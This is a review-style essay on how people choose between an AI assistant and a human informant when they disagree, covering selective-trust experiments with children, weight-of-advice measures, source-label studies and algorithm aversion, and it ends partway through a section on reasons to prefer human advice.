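# How people decide between an AI assistant and a human informant when they disagree

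## How a choice between disagreeing informants is studied

People learn most of what they know from others, including parents, teachers, doctors, newspapers and, lately, AI assistants. When these sources contradict each other, people have to choose which to believe. For years, psychologists studied this choice using disagreements between people, testing young children who heard two names for one object and adults who heard advice after making an estimate. In more recent experiments, researchers have replaced one side with a machine to examine whether people believe the person or the machine, what influences their choice, and whether they end up with the right answer. The published findings conflict, partly because researchers pose the choice in different ways.

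Suppose a woman wants to wash a rug that has lost its care label. Her AI assistant tells her that a cold machine wash is safe, but a friend tells her the rug will shrink. She can't check without risking the rug. The assistant and the friend are both *informants*, sources, human or machine, that tell someone something she has not checked herself. If the woman believes one of them more because of what she knows about it, such as how often it has been right, she is showing *selective trust*. If the friend objected after hearing the assistant's answer, the objection is a *human correction*, a person's statement that an AI's answer is wrong, made to someone who has received that answer.

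### The conflicting-informants task

The usual laboratory method for studying a choice between disagreeing informants comes from research on children. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to one speaker who named things correctly and one who did not, and then let both speakers teach them new words. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, describe the procedure in enough detail to follow.

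The experiment opens with a history phase. The child watches short films in which a man puts a familiar object on a table and asks two women in different coloured shirts what it is called. One woman might call a brush a brush while the other calls it a plate, and the child already knows who is right. Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of four objects each woman named correctly: four against none, three against none, four against one and, in a second experiment, three against one. These graded records let an experimenter distinguish a child who keeps a rough count of errors from one who stops trusting an informant after a single mistake. Each actor played the accurate part for half the children, so a liking for a particular face or shirt could not produce the result.

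The children then see objects they cannot name, such as a sprinkler head. Before each film, the experimenter asks which of the two women the child would like to ask (an *ask* trial). In the film, one woman calls the object a danu and the other calls it a modi, and the experimenter then asks the child which it is (an *endorse* trial). The names are invented, so a child who ignores the women's records should pick the more accurate woman about half the time.

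Children's choice of whom to ask can differ from their choice of whose answer to endorse. When one woman had given three right answers and another had given one, four-year-olds favoured the more accurate woman when endorsing an answer, but not when choosing whom to ask. An ask trial corresponds to deciding whether to open a chatbot or phone a friend, before either has answered, and an endorse trial corresponds to choosing between their answers when they disagree.

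A choice in this task does not by itself show the reasoning behind it. A child might choose the accurate woman's word because she seems to know more, or only because the child paid her more attention after the other woman's odd answers. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order. Five-year-olds heard the conflicting claims first and learned only afterwards which speaker called an apple a house. Most still sided with the speaker who turned out to be reliable. Extra attention to the reliable speaker cannot explain this result, because the children heard the claims before they knew which speaker was reliable.

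Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, gave Spanish schoolchildren and undergraduates booklets in which each question had one answer from their real science teacher and one from a website. The history phase was a single question with a familiar answer, the sound a dog makes, to which one source gave a made-up word. This error did not make participants less likely to choose that source afterward. Guerrero and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the made-up word for an unusual but possible term, in which case the history phase never showed them a clear mistake. The booklets also recorded participants' choices but not their reasons, so someone who chose the teacher once and the website once may have trusted both equally, or may have judged the answers and ignored their sources.

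### The judge-advisor task

Adults usually face a different arrangement, the *judge-advisor task*. The participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can work out the *weight of advice*, the distance the person moved as a share of the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

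Someone who first estimates a distance at 100 kilometres, hears 160 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 30/60, or 0.5. Staying at 100 gives a weight of 0, adopting 160 gives 1, retreating to 85 gives −0.25 and overshooting to 190 gives 1.5. Weights below 0 or above 1 are rare, perhaps fewer than 5% of cases, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), and researchers often reset them to 0 or 1. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then close to zero, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

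If the listener's and the advisor's estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is the listener's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. That weight is 0.5 when the advisor is as accurate as the listener, and 0.8 when the advisor's typical error is half as large. People put less weight than this even on human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice, and a meta-analysis cited in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* puts the average weight at 0.39. A weight of 0.3 on a chatbot's estimate is therefore not evidence of distrust in chatbots, since the same person might give a colleague's estimate the same weight. Logg and colleagues point out that comparing an algorithm only with the participant's own judgement cannot separate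 too little trust in the machine from too much trust in oneself. The comparison therefore has to include a human advisor.

Averages also hide how individuals respond to advice. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it fully while the rest ignore it.

Many questions, including the one about the rug, have only two possible answers, so researchers can't measure how far a person's answer moves. Instead, they count two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict, for example, whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave a first answer with a confidence rating, read the prediction of an AI that was right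 70% of the time, and answered again. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people the AI persuaded from those who agreed with it all along.

How often people agree with an AI doesn't show how often they reject its right answers or accept its wrong ones. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-answer questions, two listeners can each side with it 88 times and still get different scores. One who follows it on 76 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones gets 84 questions correct. One who follows it on 72 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones gets 76 correct.

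### Direct conflict, changed labels and stated preference

The tasks can compare humans and machines in quite different ways, but reviews of the field often present the results together as though they measured the same thing.

In a direct conflict, the participant sees both answers at once. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and showed some of them an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion from another person. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance, more sharply where the peers disagreed with the AI more often, but accuracy did not change significantly. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The results were much the same, so the effect came from the content of the second opinion.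 Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who sides with a person against an AI trusts people more or finds that person's answer more plausible.

An experiment with a single disagreement also captures only people's initial preference between advisors, not how it changes with experience. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants, most of whom chose repeatedly between gambles with undisclosed odds while a human and an algorithm gave conflicting advice. They came to prefer whichever advisor favoured the gamble that paid better most of the time, even though such a gamble can pay less on average. This often reversed their initial preference.

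The second design keeps the advice fixed and changes the *source label*, which is what experimenters tell participants about who produced the advice, whatever its real origin. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. This was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound off the true weight. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told that an algorithm had calculated it, and 0.30 when told that it was the average estimate of other participants. Since the advice was identical, only beliefs about its source can explain the difference. Researchers call it *algorithm appreciation* when people give more weight to a machine's advice than to equally good human advice, and *algorithm aversion* when they give it less.

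Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used the same logic on four tasks in which participants chose between two answers on a sliding scale. All participants were told that their source was 80% accurate. When judging paintings, they changed their response in 52% of cases after advice labeled as AI and 46% after advice labeled as human. When spotting sarcasm, they did so in 34% of cases after AI-labeled advice and 40% after human-labeled advice. Among participants who changed their response, the label made no significant difference to the size of the change.

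A label experiment therefore shows only what a source's name adds when everything else is equal. In ordinary life little else is equal, because chatbots and friends differ in what they say and how they say it. The exact wording of the label also matters, because "another participant" is a weaker alternative to an algorithm than the average of several hundred people. Participants in most label experiments also see only one source. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants saw both sources together, but that result may not hold in other experiments. In an experiment with two evaluators, about whether people think an AI means well, an effect appeared only when the sources were contrasted with each other.

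In the third design, participants receive no advice but read descriptions and say whom they would rather consult or trust with a decision. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments, with 841 participants, that had people compare algorithms with human decision-makers for financial and romantic decisions. Such answers bear on whether someone opens a chatbot at all, but they are a poor guide to how that person will use its advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that the source people said they preferred did not predict whether or how they used its advice. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people forecasting world events chose an advisor before receiving its advice. They tended to choose one that combined human and algorithm, but they revised their forecasts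 no differently whichever advisor they chose.

Comparing studies with different designs has produced at least one apparent contradiction. Feedback on results seemed to make people less favorable to algorithms in one type of forecasting and more favorable in another. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that studies of the first type had asked people to choose a forecast, while studies of the second had measured how much they took advice. When they used the choice method for the second type, the difference disappeared.

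Ratings collected after real advice are not a much safer guide to what people will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a live chat with another participant, or no chat. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large gap. Yet average donations were £25.80 after the AI, £28.30 after the human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not significant. The source of advice could still affect behaviour in other settings. In this experiment, AI and human advisors who named a sum suggested almost the same one, so their advice gave donors little reason to diverge, and a donation has no right answer. The experiment also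 suggests a problem for studies that rely on labels, because only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed they had, although Maier and colleagues had truthfully told them so.

### What a good choice would be

Researchers need a standard for how much trust in the AI is right before they can say that people trust it too much. For a question with two possible answers, they can calculate that standard using simple probability, because exactly one informant is correct when the two disagree.

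Suppose the AI is right on 80% of such questions and the human on 70%, with independent errors. Only the AI is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and only the human is right in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 24/38 of those, or 63%. The other rows below change one figure at a time.

| AI right | Human right | Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree |
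|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 6% (independent errors) | 38% | 63% |
| 80% | 90% | 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 31% |
| 80% | 70% | 15% (shared errors) | 20% | 75% |

The last row describes informants who tend to fail on the same questions, perhaps because the friend learned about rugs from the websites the AI was trained on. They disagree less often, and the more accurate informant is right in a larger share of the disagreements. However many errors the two have in common, the percentage of cases in which only the AI is right, minus the percentage in which only the human is, always equals the difference between their accuracies, here ten points. A listener with no other information should therefore always back the more accurate informant.

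A listener who always follows an AI that is right 80% of the time over a human who is right 70% of the time is making the best choice available, but her measured over-reliance is total because she follows every one of the AI's mistakes. Over-reliance therefore includes some errors that result from sensible choices. To do better, she needs some sign of when the human is right and the AI is wrong. If she could spot every such case, her accuracy would rise from 80% to 94% with independent errors, but only to 85% with shared ones. Without such a sign, a second opinion mostly reduces over-reliance by increasing under-reliance, which is close to what Lu and colleagues observed.

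The arithmetic rests on assumptions that often fail in real cases. It assumes that the accuracy figures are known and apply to the kind of question at hand, but a chatbot that is right on 80% of household questions may do much worse on rugs. It also averages over both directions of disagreement. If the AI's mistakes are mostly calling things washable when they are not, its "safe" answers deserve less trust than its "unsafe" ones. Finally, it assumes that the listener has no opinion of her own and that the human has no private knowledge of the case. If a friend who is right about laundry 70% of the time once washed the same rug in the same machine, the listener should trust the friend over the chatbot.

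## The view that people hold humans and AI to the same standards

On this view, people check every informant with the same few cues, and a chatbot gains or loses trust for the same reasons a person does. The woman with the rug would judge her AI assistant as she would judge a stranger at the launderette, by asking whether it knows about rugs and whether she has any reason to fear being misled. Two people who apply this standard can still side with different informants, if one thinks the assistant knows more about laundry and the other thinks the friend does.

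### Epistemic vigilance

The view grew out of an account of how people protect themselves when they learn from one another. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, or watching for the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to have some effect on their listeners, which a falsehood sometimes achieves better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers would often gain by deceiving them, and listening might no longer be worth the risk. Since people rely on each other for most of what they know, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

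People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. Listeners likewise interpret a statement as if they were going to accept it, while checking for reasons to doubt it.

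A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has accurate information and intends to share it with this listener. Both can change with the subject and the situation. For example, an expert on Japanese prints stops being a good source when she has one to sell. Keeping track of competence and benevolence takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had looked without a time limit.

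Sperber and colleagues were writing about human speakers, but their account can arguably be extended to machines because neither of its conditions, competence and benevolence, depends on what kind of thing the informant is. A chatbot has a record of right and wrong answers, it can sound sure or unsure, and other sources can agree or disagree with it. Benevolence is harder to apply to a chatbot because it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything, although a user can still wonder what the company behind it wants.

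### Four cues in experiments with people

Much of the experimental support comes from developmental psychologists, including Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig. In studies with human informants, they tested the cues one at a time to see whether young children use them.

The best-known cue is past accuracy. In *Trust in Testimony*, the three- and four-year-olds who could say in both tasks which speaker had been right or wrong went on to prefer the accurate speaker's new words, while the rest chose indiscriminately. The preference therefore seems to depend on noticing who had been accurate. Older children can give a speaker's past accuracy as their reason. Schütte and colleagues asked the 29 five-year-olds who had sided with the reliable speaker to explain their choice, and 16 mentioned her reliability.

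Children also pay attention to how sure a speaker sounds. Confidence is useful only if it goes with being right, so a careful listener needs to know a speaker's *calibration*, the match between how sure she sounds and how often she is right. Suppose two people each answer ten questions and get seven right, and one says "definitely" every time. The other says "definitely" for her seven right answers and "maybe" for her three wrong ones. They are equally accurate, but a listener can use only the second person's confidence to judge which answers to believe.

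When they can, adults judge informants by their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and that after an error the less confident witness could seem more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney then had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People were more likely to believe the witness who had shown good calibration, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. Someone whose chatbot and friend disagree faces a similar choice, and could in principle judge both by their calibration.

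It is less clear when children start to use calibration. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011) reports four experiments that compared five- and six-year-olds with adults. Both groups used accuracy and confidence, but only adults placed less trust in informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults also used calibration less when doing a second task at the same time, which suggests that comparing confidence with accuracy takes mental effort and may be too demanding for children. Other work suggests that the ability appears earlier. The University of British Columbia (UBC, 2014) describes an experiment in which Patricia Brosseau-Liard and colleagues showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two adults talking about familiar animals. One adult hesitantly made true statements, such as that whales live in the water, and the other confidently made false ones. By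 five, children were wary of the overconfident speaker. They may have been attending only to accuracy, but a later study from the same university, reported in *The key to teaching young children is accuracy and confidence* (Lucas, 2020), found that four- and five-year-olds did keep track of how well a person's confidence had matched what she knew.

Agreement among informants is a third cue. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, showed three- and four-year-olds a group of people who were asked which of several objects an unfamiliar word referred to. In one experiment three people out of four pointed to the same object, and in the other two out of three did. The children sided with the majority against the dissenter. Then everyone left except the dissenter and one member of the majority, who gave conflicting names for new objects. The children still mistrusted the dissenter.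 Pressure to conform cannot easily explain this, because by then there was only one person on each side. The children seem to have taken the earlier agreement as a sign of who knew the names of things.

Young children do not always follow a majority. Sperber and colleagues mention experiments in which most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over the plainly false judgements of several adults. Agreement counts for more when listeners cannot check the answer, as is usually the case for someone who has asked a chatbot.

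The remaining cue is *perceived benevolence*, the belief that an informant wants what is good for the listener. Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber found that three-year-olds preferred a benevolent informant, even when they had only been told about the informant's character. Preferring a kind speaker is simpler than understanding deceit, which requires a child to see that the speaker believes one thing and wants the child to believe another. According to research reviewed by Sperber and colleagues, children become much more alert to dishonesty from about age four.

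The kinder of two informants can be the less expert one. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, describe earlier work in which children met characters who differed in both niceness and expertise. The children used both qualities to decide what to believe, but only niceness to make social judgements. So children distinguish niceness from knowledge, although niceness still affects what they believe. If people judge machines in the same way, a warm chatbot may get credit for knowledge it does not have, just as a warm person does.

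### The same advice with a human or an AI label

None of these experiments included a machine. The most direct evidence that adults apply the same standard to machines comes from the label experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which had four tasks involving paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and strangers' incomes. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, which the experimenters shifted at random in half of the cases. It was right 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the task.

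Vodrahalli and colleagues divide the response to advice into two stages. In the *activation* stage, a person decides whether to use the advice at all, and in the *integration* stage, she decides how far to move her answer. They counted someone as activated if she moved the slider by more than the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human affected only activation. People acted on AI-labelled advice about cities and incomes about six percentage points more often than on human-labelled advice. They also acted on AI-labelled advice more often for paintings, but not for sarcasm.

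The label effect changed direction with the task, and so did people's opinions of the two sources. Participants expected an AI to beat the average person on paintings, cities and incomes, but expected the average person to be better at spotting sarcasm. In a statistical model covering all four tasks, people whose belief in their own source was one standard deviation stronger than average had about 28% higher odds of using its advice. Once the model included that belief, the label itself had no clear effect. Confidence in one's first answer had a stronger effect. People who were one standard deviation more confident had about 44% lower odds of using the advice, whatever its source. We would expect this pattern if people judge any source by how good it is at the task and how much they need its help.

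This explanation has weaknesses. Participants gave their opinion of AI and human ability after finishing the task, so receiving advice could have shaped that opinion, although a small group asked both before and after showed no systematic change. Belief played a similar role among about 200 participants in the UK, but a weaker and statistically uncertain one among about 200 in Asia. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task and described the same advice as 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, the link between prior belief and use of the advice vanished at 65% and turned negative at 95%. That should not have happened if people simply followed whichever source they thought was better.

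In a smaller experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists to decide from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The advice they received came from an AI model trained for the task, but was again labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The doctors changed their answers in 29.7% of cases after AI-labelled advice and 29.8% after human-labelled advice, and accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. With so few participants, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The supposed human was also a stranger, whereas in practice dermatologists would usually ask a colleague they know.

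Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, reanalyzed the data from the four lay tasks. They plotted people's final beliefs against their first beliefs, separately for each label and strength of advice. These plots can show differences that an average would hide. For instance, people might move equally far on average for both labels but give way to a machine only when they were already unsure. The curves for the two labels were similar. Kovach and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because the label raised the use of AI advice on three tasks and lowered it on the fourth, so combining the tasks could hide part of the difference.

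Their own experiment had no human advisor, but it helps explain how much weight people give an AI's advice. They asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants gave the AI more weight if they thought it was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in themselves. Each extra ten points of believed accuracy was associated with about 0.034 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average was 0.34.

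Kovach and colleagues also point out a drawback of giving two sources identical advice. In their data, participants' own judgements matched the AI's recommendation only 62.5% of the time, so a human advisor who always gave the AI's answers would be unusual. Listeners may also have beliefs about how human and AI mistakes differ, and a label experiment doesn't engage those beliefs.

### Do people check at all?

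People can apply the same check to humans and machines only if they check at all, and three-year-olds often seem not to. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), an experimenter told some children the wrong location for a sticker and marked the wrong location with an arrow for others. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the opposite place, but those who heard her speak kept being misled. The children trusted speech more than the arrow even though the same person was behind both and both were equally unreliable, which looks more like a rule about speech than a general check on sources.

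But the children in the sticker study had nobody to contradict the experimenter. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) notes that three-year-olds kept following a single informant's misleading cues even after eight had been wrong, while even 18-month-olds preferred the reliable informant when two disagreed. A second answer gives children something to compare with the first, and their preference for reliable sources is robust by about age four.

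Mou and colleagues' own experiments suggest that children become vigilant towards a lone informant later. In a kindergarten, a woman the child had never met named the child's parents, correctly or incorrectly, and invited the child to come out to her car for a present. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% went with her when the names were right and 57% when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% went when the names were right and only one child went when they were wrong. Each group had only about 15 children, and agreeing to go with someone is a different decision from believing a fact, but the change with age fits the other research.

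A version of the objection applies to adults. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted while taking in a "false" signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true, as though they had accepted it first and needed further effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. Automatic acceptance disappeared in later experiments that used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as statements about whether Patrick is a good father.

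These replies support the view best when two sources conflict and the answer matters to the listener. They are less convincing when someone asks a chatbot an idle question and hears no other answer. She may accept the chatbot's answer without checking it, and might have done the same with a person's.

### Trust in a source and trust in a person

Another challenge is that trust may not rest only on evidence. The account so far is *evidential*, meaning that people infer from a speaker's record and motives whether a statement is likely to be true. On an *interpersonal* account, a person can also trust someone because of what the two owe each other. A friend who says "trust me" takes on an obligation, and the listener may believe her while knowing little about her reliability, or even with some evidence against it. If this kind of trust affects what people believe, a listener could treat a friend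 and a chatbot differently even if their records were identical, because the listener has a relationship only with the friend.

Pesch and Koenig tested whether children who trust a person less to keep her word also trust her information less. An experimenter asked 75 three- and four-year-olds to wait while she fetched the better art supplies she had promised. She returned with them for one group and came back empty-handed for another. For a third, she announced that she was keeping the best supplies for herself and brought back lesser ones. She then offered each child one marshmallow now, or two if the child could wait until she returned. Children waited an average of 734 seconds after she had kept her promise, 535 after she had come back with nothing, and 394 after she had kept the best supplies for herself. Children in the second and third groups also shared fewer coins with her. Yet when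 she and a stranger disagreed about where an object was hidden, her earlier conduct did not affect whom the children asked or believed.

Other experiments that Pesch and Koenig review show a similar separation. Infants aged 18 months were less willing to learn from someone who had named objects wrongly, but no less willing to share with her. These results support the same-standards view, since children could be disappointed in a person and still treat her as a source of facts. They do not settle the matter, though. A broken promise about crayons is weak evidence of whether someone knows where a key is, so a child who reasoned only from evidence might have ignored it too.

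The effect of familiarity is harder to assign to either account. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) had a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher give 61 children aged three to five conflicting names and functions for new objects. At all three ages, children trusted the familiar teacher more at first. They may have been loyal to her or remembered how often she had been right. The same ambiguity arises when an adult believes an old friend over a chatbot, or a chatbot she has used every day for a year over a new colleague.

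### What the view predicts when an AI and a human disagree

In the rug example, this view predicts that the woman will side with whichever informant she thinks knows more and means her well, and that the words "AI" and "friend" will affect her choice only by affecting those beliefs. If she thinks the two are equally good, she should choose between their answers on the merits. One serious mistake should reduce her trust in either of them by about the same amount, if she takes it as equally good evidence about the next answer. A correction from a human should also influence her as much as one from another AI with the same record. This last prediction fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a second opinion had much the same effect whether people thought it came from a peer or from another AI.

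These predictions are only worth testing if researchers measure people's beliefs about the sources separately from their preferences. Otherwise, researchers can explain any preference by saying that people must have thought the source they preferred was more competent. If people rated a human and an AI as equally competent and well-meaning but still preferred one, that would count against the view.

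Recent experiments with live conversations support part of this view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss reasoning questions with an advisor that was in fact a language model, and told them the right answer after each conversation. They instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student in 95% of cases if it had been right all four times, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. A record of accuracy therefore affects trust in a machine, as it does trust in a person, but the model was still persuasive after four errors in a row. People can judge an advisor by its record only if they find out who was right, and when Jones and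 colleagues stopped telling students the right answers, the students no longer relied more on the accurate model than on the inaccurate one.

The same research gives less support to a stricter version of the view, that equal records earn equal trust. In an experiment that compared language models with human advisors, and again gave feedback, participants sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than the human. People applying a single standard could still produce this gap if the models argued better, since each advisor made its case in its own words. To test this, researchers would have to give human and AI advisors the same arguments as well as the same records.

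## The view that people side with the human

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students sided with the AI more often than with the human. Much of the older research found the opposite, and it inspired the view that people side with the human. Holders of this view accept that people use machines all the time, but claim that people trust a human informant over a machine with the same record, and sometimes over a machine with a better one. On this view, the woman with the rug would believe her friend over her assistant even if she thought that both knew the same amount about laundry.

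### Choosing the worse forecaster

The view grew out of a puzzle about why people often preferred humans even though formulas made better forecasts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and formula-based forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies put their advantage at about 10% on average. Yet Logg and colleagues recount that people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and that people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's.

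In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow route will shrug it off, but might not trust a GPS again if it had picked the same route.

They tested this in five studies. In one, 354 people chose between a statistical model and another person to predict how business students had ranked in their class, based on the students' application data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw 15 by an earlier participant, some saw both sets and some saw neither. Those who saw forecasts were shown the true result after each one. Participants then chose whether the model or the person would make ten more forecasts on their behalf, and earned $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

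The model's forecasts would have earned $1.79 on average, and the human's $1.38. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human's forecasts did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants expected too much at the start. Those who had seen no forecasts thought that the model would land within five percentiles of the actual result 53% of the time and the human 45%. The bonuses imply true figures of about 18% and 14%, so both fell short by a similar amount, but participants lost more confidence in the model. Those who watched only the model cut their estimate for it by 15 points, to 38%, while those who watched only the human cut theirs by 8 points, to 37%.

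Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. If they held both to the same standard, they should have split about evenly. However, that result pools all five studies, and in four of them the human was the participant. Only 354 of the 2,367 participants were choosing between the model and someone else. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although that comparison is between separate experiments. Part of the apparent preference for humans may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

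### Tasks that seem to need a human

People reject algorithms more on some subjects than on others. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants, in which people relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, meaning open to interpretation or dependent on intuition. One experiment counted clicks on advertisements. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm, no real difference. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

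In another experiment, all participants could use an algorithm's prediction of a stock index, but some first read that numerical indicators determine stock prices and others that feelings and intuition do. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. When participants had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the difference almost disappeared (0.40 and 0.36).

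These results fit the same-standards view about as well as they fit this one. If people avoid a dating algorithm because they think it gives bad dating advice, they are judging its competence, as they would judge a plumber who offered legal advice. The same-standards view fits less well with the finding that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance persuaded people less when the task seemed subjective. Someone who judged only by the record should accept an algorithm with a good record on any subject, unless she doubts that anyone can measure success in that subject, which might be a reasonable doubt about dating advice.

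### Acting on advice and judging it

The preference for humans also seems to depend on whether people have to do anything with the advice. In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, Jin, Yang and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that people generally preferred the human's recommendation when they had to decide whether to accept it. When they were bystanders who only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced, there was no significant difference. The preference was also weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of a health plan, which people rate just as highly when it comes from an AI but are more likely to adopt when it comes from a human.

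That would explain why a person can praise a chatbot's answer and then do what her friend says. But the decisions in experiments are often imaginary. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study in which participants imagined having either a tumour or a portfolio of oil companies, and chose between acting at once and waiting a year. In both scenarios, they moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. They moved about equally towards the AI in each, but further towards the doctor than towards the financial adviser, so the larger gap in the medical scenario came from extra trust in doctors rather than extra distrust of AI.

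In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when they had real money at stake. They may have preferred to rely on themselves, though, so the result doesn't show that they would have turned to another person.

A poster from a psychology conference in May 2026 complicates the distinction between acting and judging. In *Parents Rate Expert and Family Advice As More Trustworthy Than AI*, Fleck Dillen, Mclain and colleagues (2026) had parents read advice about children's sleep and anger attributed to an expert, to family or friends, or to ChatGPT. Parents rated all of the advice positively, but they considered the expert and family sources more trustworthy and more ethical than the AI. Jin and colleagues' result would suggest no gap, because the parents were only judging the advice. Perhaps they had their own children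 in mind, which would make the subject feel close. Or perhaps rating advice differs from rating its source, since a parent can think a bedtime routine sensible and still think less of whoever suggested it. The poster does not show whether any parent would have followed a relative's advice over the chatbot's.

People may also want different things from each source. Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov asked how much guidance people would like on health and finance. According to the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, people preferred an AI to lay out the options and leave the choice to them, but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. Someone with this preference might let her friend decide what happens to the rug even if she believes everything the assistant tells her about wool and detergent. However, these answers were about hypothetical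 advice, and Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people already use AI systems that make decisions for them.

### Reasons to believe a person and reasons to prefer one

An answer is no truer because a human gave it, so trusting it more for that reason needs a justification. The usual justifications are that a person is accountable for her advice, knows the particular case, and shares the consequences. Any of these could be a reason to believe her, or only a reason to prefer dealing with her.

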